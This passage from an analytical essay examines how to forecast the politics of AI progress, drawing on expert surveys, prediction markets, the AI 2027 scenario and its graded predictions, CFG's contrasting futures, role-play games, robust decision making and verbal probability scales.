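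An official who consults a single expert will therefore tend to get a range that is too narrow, about 70% as wide as the pooled one, even if the expert is candid. Consulting a second expert helps only if the official's range includes the disagreement between the two. Averaging their central estimates and quoting one expert's range would discard half of the variance.

The first three surveys were about AI progress, science and adoption, so the even split may not hold for political questions. Those could easily divide experts more, because people can disagree about AI, governments, or both. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less from how fast they expected AI to progress. If politics is similar, most of the disagreement would remain even with better forecasts of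 AI capabilities.

Neither part of the variance includes errors that all the experts share. LEAP asked its experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post published on Astral Codex Ten that November, lists this figure among their underestimates of AI progress. A panel that underestimates AI progress may also expect political reactions later than they will happen, even if its members disagree widely.

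### A share reported as a probability

Combining forecasts for slow and rapid progress requires knowing how likely each scenario is. The survey that Murphy and colleagues reported asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which Murphy and colleagues originally reported as the chances experts gave each scenario.

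The probability of rapid progress is easy to confuse with the share of panelists expected to call progress rapid, but the two can differ completely. One expert might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panelist will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that none will. Another might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Both could give 23% as the expected share, though only the first thinks rapid progress is possible.

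The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The expert who expects all or nothing minimizes expected squared error by answering 23%, the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes. If the rule used absolute error, the same expert should answer 0%, the more likely outcome. The institute uses squared error, but panelists partway through a long survey may not have worked out what this implied. At least one later admitted misreading the question.

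After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. It was sensible to ask about the panel's future opinion because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but researchers will be able to count the panelists' answers and score the forecasts.

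The correction affects political forecasts because an expected share of the panel cannot be used to weight a conditional forecast. Karger and colleagues asked each respondent directly for the probability of each scenario, and the average economist gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 61.4%. Political forecasters need this kind of number, although it is harder to score.

### AI as an election issue in 2028

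Forecasting sites have open questions about how much AI will matter to American voters in 2028. The most ambitious is a Metaculus question about Gallup's January 2028 poll on the country's most important problem. The Metaculus estimate is 11.7%, down from 19.3% about a year earlier.

Even the lower estimate would make AI one of the country's leading concerns. For comparison, a comment that Metaculus lists among its key factors gives recent figures of 14% for immigration, 9% for inflation and 5% for democracy. The top three factors are all reasons to expect a lower number for AI. One is that all technology issues together had stayed below 0.5% through three years of rapid progress in AI. The forecasters clearly know this, so they must expect something to change.

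McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, predicts in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. The argument starts from estimates that the capabilities of leading models double about every four months. Eight more doublings before the election would make the best models roughly 250 times more capable. McGuire expects the resulting job losses, security threats and government surveillance to affect voters personally, and notes that AI is already unpopular, with 26% of voters viewing it positively and 46% negatively.

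The weak step in McGuire's argument is from disruption to salience. Respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 were about right on AI progress but greatly overestimated public concern. McGuire could correctly reply that most of the disruption had not yet arrived. But voters who lose their jobs to AI may tell pollsters that their top issue is the economy, and a candidate may talk about wages rather than AI policy. McGuire gives neither a probability nor a measure of importance, so supporters and critics could both claim to have been right.

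Traders on Manifold have been more cautious. In May 2026 they gave a 64% chance that AI would be among voters' five most important issues before the 2028 election, judged by the share of people who rate each issue extremely or very important. McGuire expects AI to rank first, so on this measure the traders' chance of that was at most 64%, and probably much lower. They also gave a 60% chance that AI would rank at least as high as abortion in Gallup's poll in 2028, a far easier test because only about 1% of Americans named abortion in April 2025.

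### Policies that economists were asked about

Karger and colleagues asked respondents how each of six economic policies would affect output and labor force participation, and whether they supported it. The survey did not ask how likely any government was to adopt these policies.

Support for a policy predicts its adoption poorly, especially where economists and voters disagree. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% supported a job guarantee. The general public favored all three. Retraining is probably the most likely of the three to be adopted, since local officials also preferred it in the survey by Hatz and colleagues. A job guarantee could still become law if enough voters wanted it and politicians ignored the economists.

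The economic forecasts are more useful. Experts expected that if AI progress was rapid, the share of adults who are working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. Spread evenly over 24 years, that would be about 400,000 jobs a year, which voters might not notice as a single event or blame on AI. If the experts are right about the total but most of the losses come within a few years, the political reaction could be very different.

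A forecaster who uses these figures to predict political reactions also risks counting those reactions twice. Economists named policy responses among their reasons for expecting growth to stay near its historical trend, so their economic forecasts already assume some political reaction.

### Conditional forecasts and causes

Conditional forecasts let people find out what they disagree about. Suppose one expert gives a 30% chance that the United States will nationalize an AI company and another gives 10%. They may agree about politics and differ only on how fast AI will advance. If their forecasts are still as far apart when both assume rapid progress, arguing about AI timelines will not settle the disagreement.

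Conditional forecasts also stay useful when opinions about AI change. If a breakthrough makes rapid progress look twice as likely, a reader can give more weight to the panel's forecast for that scenario without waiting for another survey. Readers can use conditional forecasts to check a panelist's consistency too, because the panelist's overall probability must lie between their lowest and highest probabilities for the separate scenarios.

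The main drawback of conditional forecasts is that researchers can never score most of them. If AI progress is rapid, nobody will learn how accurate the panel's forecasts about politics under slow progress would have been. Prediction markets have the same problem and must refund traders when the condition is not met.

Readers easily mistake a conditional forecast for a claim about causes. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a forecaster asked in 2025 whether the economy was more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats won the 2026 elections. The correct answer could be yes even if a Democratic victory did no economic harm, because a bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and might last into 2027.

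The same thing could happen with AI and democracy. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an intense arms race with China. With the race, there is a 60% chance of rapid AI progress and a 30% chance that a particular democracy becomes authoritarian. Without it, those chances are 20% and 10%. Suppose also that, once we know whether there is a race, the speed of AI progress makes no difference to democracy. The chance of democratic failure given rapid progress is then

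(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.10 / 0.40 = 25%

and without rapid progress it is

(0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.60 ≈ 17%

In this example, a panel of perfect forecasters would report a gap of eight points even though slowing AI down would not protect democracy. The Forecasting Research Institute rightly says that its scenarios only "partially" identify the added risk from rapid progress.

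Politics can also affect whether the condition is met. A strict law in 2027 might prevent AI from progressing rapidly by 2030. Rapid progress would then occur mostly in futures where governments had not acted early. Panelists could therefore be right to consider early restrictions less likely if progress is rapid than if it is slow, even if each advance in AI makes governments more inclined to impose them.

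Someone who only wants to know what to expect, such as a company planning for 2030, can use the gap between the two scenarios whether or not AI causes it. But a legislator who wants to slow AI down to protect democracy needs to know whether it does.

Adding more conditions is one way to get closer to causes. In the arms-race example, a panel that gave separate forecasts with and without the race would find that the speed of AI progress made no difference in either case. But ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI forecasters could handle them, and reports that at least one company already tries something similar. The choice of conditions still matters, because a panel that held unemployment fixed would miss any damage that AI did to democracy by putting people out of work.

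It is also unclear how well AI systems answer conditional questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the blog post, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute now plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. This would show whether a system can tell causes from correlations in a game with known rules, but not whether it can identify what drives a real government's decisions about AI.

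## Scenarios and simulation exercises

No human panel can make a separate forecast for each of 1,024 combinations of conditions. Scenario writers pick one or a few and describe in detail how events might unfold. A scenario explains how an event could come about, which probability forecasts usually leave out, but it usually doesn't include the event's probability.

Some writers tell a single detailed story, usually one they think is fairly likely. Others describe several contrasting futures so that readers can check whether their plans would work in all of them. Planners at the oil company Shell made the second approach famous in the early 1970s, when one of their scenarios included a sharp rise in oil prices shortly before one happened.

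### Political claims in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and four coauthors, is the best-known single storyline about AI, and Vice President Vance said he had read it. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose systems take over AI research during 2027 while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to catch up. In one ending, the United States keeps racing and an AI system kills everyone, and in the other, the United States slows down.

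*AI 2027* tells a story close to the one its authors considered most likely, but they did not think it more likely than not. They thought a "superhuman coder", an AI better at programming than any engineer at a leading AI company, was most likely to arrive in 2027 or 2028, and their median dates were between 2028 and 2030. They also described their account of 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than the rest.

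Most of the dated political claims are about 2027:

| Date in the story | Claim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalize its AI research around one company | Had not happened by August |
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Due by December 31 |
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon quietly begins contracting directly with the leading AI company | Happened in June 2025 |
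| February 2027 | The president considers nationalizing OpenBrain and decides against it | Not due |
| July 2027 | 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove | Not due |
| August 2027 | The White House plans how it could seize other companies' data centers | Not due |
| October 2027 | 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem | Not due; Gallup's latest figure for technology is 1% |
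| October 2027 | Congress issues subpoenas, and officials join a committee that oversees OpenBrain | Not due |

The Pentagon claim came true more than a year early. OpenAI received a defense contract worth up to $200 million two months after the scenario appeared, and Anthropic, Google and xAI received similar ones in July 2025. *AI 2027 Tracker*, which checked 53 of the scenario's predictions in April 2026, also found that relations between the Pentagon and AI companies were ahead of schedule, while computing power and benchmark scores were mostly behind. The prediction was fairly easy to make, because OpenAI had already dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024.

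The claim about China was bolder, and it failed. In the story, Beijing makes its AI companies share their research and sends most new chips to a site beside a nuclear power plant. The authors wrote in August 2026 that they would probably have heard if anything like that had happened. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, made a similar prediction about the United States, expecting a formal government project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. That prediction is still open. A two-year scorecard of the series found no such project by mid-2026, though national security agencies were becoming more involved.

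Even if the organizers and the police agreed on the size of the crowd, a protest of 10,000 people would be weak evidence that the movement is growing. The anti-nuclear rally after Three Mile Island drew 65,000 people to the same city.

The story's account of 2026 leaves out two of that year's main political developments, local opposition to data centers and government control over model releases. Voters expressed their opposition to data centers in dozens of ballot measures. By May, Fortune (2026) was describing reports that Trump might have the government review AI models before release, a reversal of his hands-off approach. In June his administration cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit another. In the story, OpenBrain decides to withhold a dangerous model in January 2027, and when it releases a cheaper one to the public that July, the president protects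 the company from rivals who want regulation. The real government intervened earlier and against a leading company's wishes.

Americans' distrust of AI also came early. In polls collected in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that February, 58% of respondents trusted AI little or not at all, and 79% did not trust companies to use it responsibly. These figures are not approval ratings for one company, but they make the story's 60% disapproval seem unsurprising. The story's 20% who name AI as the top problem would be far more surprising, since Gallup's figure would have to grow twentyfold in a year.

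### How its authors grade it

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its own scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantity a pace, where 100% means that reality was on schedule and 50% that it was moving half as fast as in the scenario. It puts the overall pace at about 65% and most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. The overall figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 quantities were about computing power, so the paper weights each category equally to keep those seven from dominating. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%.

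These grades provide almost no evidence about political foresight, because the chapters on 2025 contain hardly any politics. The August 2026 regrade, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), is more useful. It raises the pace to between 70% and 90%, and identifies the public salience of AI as the authors' biggest error. They wonder whether they chose the wrong measure, because AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier, but the survey they used shows no change. They may be right, but readers have reason for some suspicion when forecasters replace a measure after it has contradicted their forecast. Their case would be stronger if they named the new measure now and predicted its result for October 2027.

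Scaling the scenario's timeline by a single pace is also a poor way to reschedule its political events. In the scenario, a whistleblower's leak sets off the backlash in October 2027, 30 months after publication. At 90% of the scenario's speed, the leak would come in January 2028. At 70% it would come in November 2028, the month of the next presidential election, and at 65%, February's figure, it would come just after a new president took office. Elections and terms of office don't slow down when AI does, so the politician responding to the leak could be a lame duck, a candidate or a newcomer. A forecaster who accepts the scenario's technical story but thinks it is running late therefore has to forecast the politics again.

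Since August the authors have also stated that their timelines assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Before then, their supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, although some of the authors had explicitly not allowed for them. Predicting when an AI capability will actually arrive therefore also requires a political forecast. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that made its own version of the original timeline model, included one from the start. Its forecasters expected superhuman coders later than the authors did, and gave government intervention as one of three reasons.

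### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo had written a similar story, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It covers 2022 to 2026 year by year, with each year following from the last. Scott Alexander, who coauthored AI 2027, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the earlier story could pass for a slightly garbled history of the period. Collier (2026) reviewed the story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and found its technical predictions "frighteningly accurate".

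His political predictions were much less accurate. Kokotajlo predicted a fight between the United States and China over chips but expected it in 2024, whereas the main American export controls came in October 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to become so effective that by 2026 liberals and conservatives in the West would use separate internet services and AI systems. This split did not happen. Conservatives did get friendlier platforms, but mainly because Elon Musk bought Twitter, and many left-wing users stayed.

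Kokotajlo explains that he extended a political trend that then reversed. In 2021, many technology companies seemed to be moderating content in ways that favored the left. He assumed that they would keep doing so with better tools and that their opponents would leave. Instead, the practice fell out of favor, and some companies came to support Trump. He is not certain that he was wrong about the propaganda itself, because people who run bot networks do not publish their results.

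He told Collier that he had made his technical predictions by asking what the obvious next step would be once each capability existed. That method has no good equivalent in politics, where the next step is often a reaction against the last one. This is only one essay, and people still discuss it largely because it turned out well. But the contrast between its technical and political predictions matches AI Digest's survey for 2025, in which forecasters did well on benchmarks and badly on public concern.

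### Why detail makes a story less likely

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because the longer version can come true only if the shorter one does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leak in *AI 2027* has a 30% chance of happening and that, given the steps before each, the subpoenas have a 60% chance, the 20% score in Gallup's poll has a 25% chance, and the joint oversight committee has a 30% chance. The whole sequence then has only about a 1.4% chance.

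Yet people often find a more detailed scenario easier to believe. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 professional forecasters at a conference. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the other group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The average answers (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, although the second event is a special case of the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

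Concrete details can also hide how unsure an author is. The fictional Pentagon contract has a particular legal form and priority rating, but the authors write in a footnote that they are not at all confident in this choice and made it for concreteness. Inference Magazine's critical review, *AI 2027*, points to the technical forecasts behind the story. For one step toward a superhuman coder, one author's 80% interval ran from one month to four years. A story needs a single date, so readers who skip the supporting documents won't see that range.

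Kokotajlo accepts that a complete story is much less likely to be true than a few targeted claims, and regards stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting. He told Collier that writing out every step tests an idea. The author sometimes finds a plot hole that nobody can fix, or discovers that every step toward a seemingly crazy future makes sense. Stories also help people arguing about abstractions such as "fast takeoff" find out whether they mean the same thing. They can raise new questions too. Kokotajlo began to wonder what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings only when his 2021 story reached the point where users would be asking chatbots about them.

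The part about plot holes is convincing, since a contradiction is a good reason to reject a story, however vivid it is. It is riskier to trust a story because each step makes sense. That impression misled Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters, so it should raise an author's confidence only a little. Readers who find the whole story absurd can also be wrong to dismiss all its parts. A joint committee of officials and AI executives could follow a cyberattack, a war or a bankruptcy as well as a leak, so it is more likely than any one story that leads to it.

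Concrete scenarios are also easier to criticize. A reviewer in Inference Magazine thinks the ending in which America keeps racing gets great-power politics wrong. In that ending, American officials are "jubilant" at the prospect of a decisive advantage over China, and the president gambles that China will not go to war. The reviewer argues that both governments would fear anything that undermined nuclear deterrence and would want ways to verify each other's capabilities. The dialogue on AI that Trump announced after his September 2026 summit with Xi fits the reviewer's view slightly better, but neither country then had a lead close to the one in the story.

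### Sets of contrasting futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, took the other approach. CFG's *The future of AI* contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios range from a plateau, in which AI stops improving much and settles into narrow uses, to a takeoff, in which it improves itself rapidly. The other three are about corporate dominance, diplomacy and an arms race.

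CFG started with 25 factors that might change important decisions and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers. Two are directly political. One is whether the American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to beat each other, and the other is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. The team discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types, and revised the scenarios with advice from 20 outside experts.

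Public backlash was among the original 25 factors, but the team left it out of the final nine. CFG defined it as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. The team wanted factors that were as independent as possible, and saw backlash as a cause of others, such as a treaty. That is a reasonable way to keep the set small, but no two of the scenarios differ mainly in how the public reacts, so policymakers can't use them to see what difference that reaction would make. Anger at AI does appear in the scenarios. In one ending of the plateau scenario, hackers misuse freely available models, crowds protest in major capitals, and the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of large models.

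CFG decided against attaching likelihoods to the scenarios so that readers would take each one seriously instead of asking which was most probable. Readers may still supply their own probabilities, perhaps by treating the ten endings as equally likely. That would badly mislead them, because CFG chose the endings partly for their relevance to policy. It left out futures in which powerful open models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, and explained that this was not because such futures are unlikely.

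The team also could not avoid judging probabilities, because discarding a future as implausible means giving it a very low probability. One of its rules excluded an arms race between governments unless AI could already speed up AI research at least threefold. Governments might well start racing earlier, just because they suspect a rival is getting close.

Different groups' scenarios are not independent evidence. CFG took early ideas from "What 2026 Looks Like", and its expert group included Kokotajlo and another *AI 2027* coauthor. If CFG's scenarios and *AI 2027* both feature an arms race with China, that should not count as two separate forecasts.

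### Role-play exercises

In a role-play exercise, each participant acts for one of the parties, and together they make up the story as they go. The best-documented one about AI is Intelligence Rising, a game that Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox described in 2020. Players from government, industry and universities form teams that represent leading AI companies and states such as the United States and China. They decide what to research, whom to cooperate with and what to keep secret, while facilitators judge the results and introduce new events.

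*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Teams repeatedly raced each other, which made the simulated world less stable. They often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cyberattacks and sudden crises repeatedly changed who was ahead.

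The 43 games have too much in common to be treated as 43 separate samples of the future. The designers decided which technologies exist, what they do and who gets a team. The players have often read the same books and articles about AI races, and many of them came because the subject worries them. No team consists of voters, so public opinion matters only if a player or facilitator brings it up. Players also face no real consequences if they risk a war over Taiwan. If nearly every game includes a race, that is good evidence that such people expect one under such rules. It would be better evidence about the world if races were just as common among players who had never heard of the idea, or under rules that made racing less rewarding.

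Simulation games are better for discovering possibilities than for estimating how likely they are. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, observed that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them. In a game, an opposing player can think of some of those things.

Role-play has nevertheless done well as a forecasting method under stricter conditions. In a 2002 study, Kesten Green used six real conflicts whose outcomes most people did not know. Some participants read a description and predicted the decision. Others took the parts of the people involved and acted out the dispute until they reached a decision, which Green counted as their forecast. Participants using unaided judgment were right 28% of the time, game theorists 37%, and role-players 64%.

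Green and Armstrong then tested whether people could get the same benefit by imagining themselves in each party's position. Their 2011 paper, which covered nine conflicts, found that they could not. Experts who tried this were right 31% of the time and novices 33%, compared with 28% for guessing, while groups of novices who interacted with each other were right 60% of the time. One person thinking about several parties apparently misses how each side's moves change what the others do, which is a reason to be wary of political scenarios that writers develop by thought alone. *AI 2027* drew on war games as well as its writers' judgment, though the writers still had to decide which moves to include.

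These results apply to Intelligence Rising only with large reservations. Green's conflicts had few parties and a short list of possible decisions, and he wrote the descriptions knowing how each had ended, which may have made the right outcome easier to reach. AI exercises cover years of invented history, and each game takes a different path. A forecaster could use role-play on a narrower conflict, such as a dispute between the White House and one AI company over a release date. Twenty separate groups could play it from the same starting point, and the organizers could record how many games ended in a government order. This method would not work for the whole transition to transformative AI, because nobody knows enough about the starting point.

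### Robust decision making

Sarma and colleagues advise using AGI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of as point estimates, but this advice doesn't specify what a government should do with the scenarios. One option is robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed at RAND and set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a proposed policy, whereas ordinary planners start by predicting the future and then choose the best policy for it. The analysts use a computer to simulate the policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the policy to deal with those failures and test it again.

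Analysts often measure success by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in some future than the best available policy would have done there:

regret = best score in that future − this policy's score

Suppose a government is choosing between three ways to control dangerous AI. It could require licenses now, accept voluntary pledges, or pass a law whose strict rules take effect only when a model fails a safety test. With invented scores from 0 to 10, the comparison might be:

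| Policy | Slow AI, calm public | Slow AI, hostile public | Fast AI, calm public | Fast AI, hostile public | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses now | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Voluntary pledges | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Law with a trigger | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The law with a trigger is within two points of the best policy in each of the four futures, but it is not the best in any of them. A planner who picked the best policy for the most likely future would therefore never choose it.

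The analysts would next look for conditions under which the policy fails. They might vary how reliable the safety test is, how long the agency takes to act and whether the next legislature repeals the law. If most of the failures came when AI was advancing fast and the agency needed more than a year to act, the government could hire and train inspectors in advance.

The government needs probabilities only at this point, and it needs to know much less about them. In the example, requiring licenses now scores higher than the trigger in every future except the one with slow AI and a calm public. If the other three futures are equally likely, licenses have a higher average score than the trigger only when the chance of that one future is below 25%, and voluntary pledges do only when it is above 62.5%. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 40% or 60% can therefore still agree on the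 trigger. Using *AI 2027* and CFG's scenarios as some of the test cases would probably be more useful than arguing over which will come true.

RAND researchers have applied the method to rivers with some success. In a 2013 study of the Colorado River, they found that Lake Mead was in most danger if the river's long-run flow averaged less than about 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Water managers can watch for both conditions. Hydrologists have good models of how a reservoir responds to drought, but nobody has a comparable model of how a legislature responds to mass unemployment or an AI disaster. In AI politics, the scores in the table would be guesses, and running thousands of futures through a bad model would not correct its errors.

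The choice of futures matters just as much. If analysts include one in which any regulation leads to conquest by a rival, every policy except doing nothing may have its largest regret in that future, which would then determine the result by itself. Someone has to judge whether that future is likely enough to include.

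## How forecasters state their uncertainty

A planner who excludes a scenario as "unlikely" may mean it has a 2% chance or a 40% chance, and colleagues can agree on the word without noticing that they disagree about the number. Forecasters can be clearer by giving a probability, a range, quantiles or weighted scenarios, or by rating their evidence separately from the probability. But each format omits something, and readers tend to fill the gap with guesses.

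### Sherman Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned the US government that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later the chair of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalls in his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the chair, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. He wondered whether they had spent five months agreeing on the wording of estimates without agreeing on what it meant.

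*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a more serious case, from before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote this meant "not too good", while Kennedy thought the odds were favorable. Nobody can know whether Kennedy would have stopped the invasion if he had read "30%".

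Kent's remedy was a chart that tied five phrases to odds, from "almost certain" (about 93%) through "probable" (about 75%) and "chances about even" down to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). He reserved "possible", with no adjective, for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds analysts could not estimate. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a false precision. Kent admitted that they had one good argument, which was that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully an analyst chooses the word. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about others.

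### Official scales

Several institutions later adopted scales like Kent's. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, requires analysts who express likelihood to use one of seven terms or a listed synonym. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar "probability yardstick". *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives the scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

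| US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
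| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

Institutions can use different words for the same probability. A 40% chance that a government will ban some use of AI is "unlikely" to US intelligence analysts, a "realistic possibility" to their British counterparts and "about as likely as not" to the IPCC. The British scale has gaps between its bands, including one at 50%, so it has no official term for an even chance. The IPCC's bands overlap, so its authors can correctly call a 95% chance "likely", although many readers would think the word meant a lower probability.

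Analysts may also ignore the scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US intelligence analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which used the official framework. If this one analyst's experience is typical, a reader who looks up "likely" in the directive may find a range that the writer did not have in mind.

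### How readers interpret the words

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes a survey of how people interpret the IPCC's terms for probability, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability the authors meant, with a lowest and a highest value. In all 25 samples, people gave probabilities closer to 50% than the authors had intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu teaches, the vast majority thought "very likely" meant around 70%, although the official definition is at least 90%.

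Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether readers understand the IPCC's terms better when the numbers appear inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". One group saw the numbers this way, while the other could consult the IPCC's table but opened it only one time in eight. On average, 27% of the table group's answers agreed with the official meaning, compared with 40% for the group that saw the numbers in the sentence. Even with the range in front of them, readers usually gave an answer outside it. The overlapping bands may have confused them, and some may have been stating their own view of the climate instead of the IPCC's.

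Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the US intelligence scale, whose bands do not overlap. They showed 924 people, more than half of them Australian, eight statements from American intelligence reports. They measured agreement by how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone thinks "very unlikely" means 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the two ranges have 10 points in common out of the 19 they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

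| Where readers could find the official range | Average overlap with it | Best estimates inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a note that appeared under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people given a link clicked on it. A glossary at the back of a report on AI policy would therefore probably help little, whereas brackets add only a few characters. The words may not be necessary. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of the same data, cites another experiment with 1,202 people, in which numerical ranges alone also did better than words alone.

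People disagreed more about the meaning of negative terms than positive ones. Their best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely". Wording can also influence decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe a study in which nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though other participants gave both phrases the same probability. Similarly, a company might prepare for an AI law if it reads that there is "some possibility" of one, but not if it reads that such a law is "quite uncertain".

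Readers' beliefs can also affect how they interpret probability terms. In the climate studies, interpretations varied with ideology and views on climate change, but Wintle and colleagues found no link between political orientation and best estimates for the intelligence statements. AI forecasts may be closer to the intelligence statements for now, because AI divides Americans less by party than most issues do. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that readers may adjust a term's meaning to the severity of the event, so they may assign different probabilities to an "unlikely" AI disaster and an "unlikely" delay to an AI bill.

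### How much accuracy rounding loses

The UK government prefers words to exact percentages so that readers don't think its judgments are more precise than they are. A Cipher Brief article goes further and proposes only four broad bands, arguing that nobody can forecast human behavior to within five percentage points. Friedman and colleagues tested whether finer distinctions contain any information, using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 participants in the Good Judgment Project. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its band on a verbal scale and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became on 380 questions. With three equal bands, for example, a forecast of 75% becomes 83.3%.

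The median increases in error were:

| Forecasters | Seven official US terms | Seven equal bands | Three bands (low, medium, high) | Two bands (likely or not) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, in groups | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Every group lost accuracy at every level of rounding, so the finer distinctions contained information. Superforecasters lost the most, partly because their original scores were so good. A forecast of 2% for an event that does not happen scores 0.0004. Rounding it to 16.7%, the middle of the lowest of three bands, raises the score to 0.028, which is 70 times as bad but still a good score. A few questions like this pushed the superforecasters' average loss with three bands to 236%, so the medians are a better guide.

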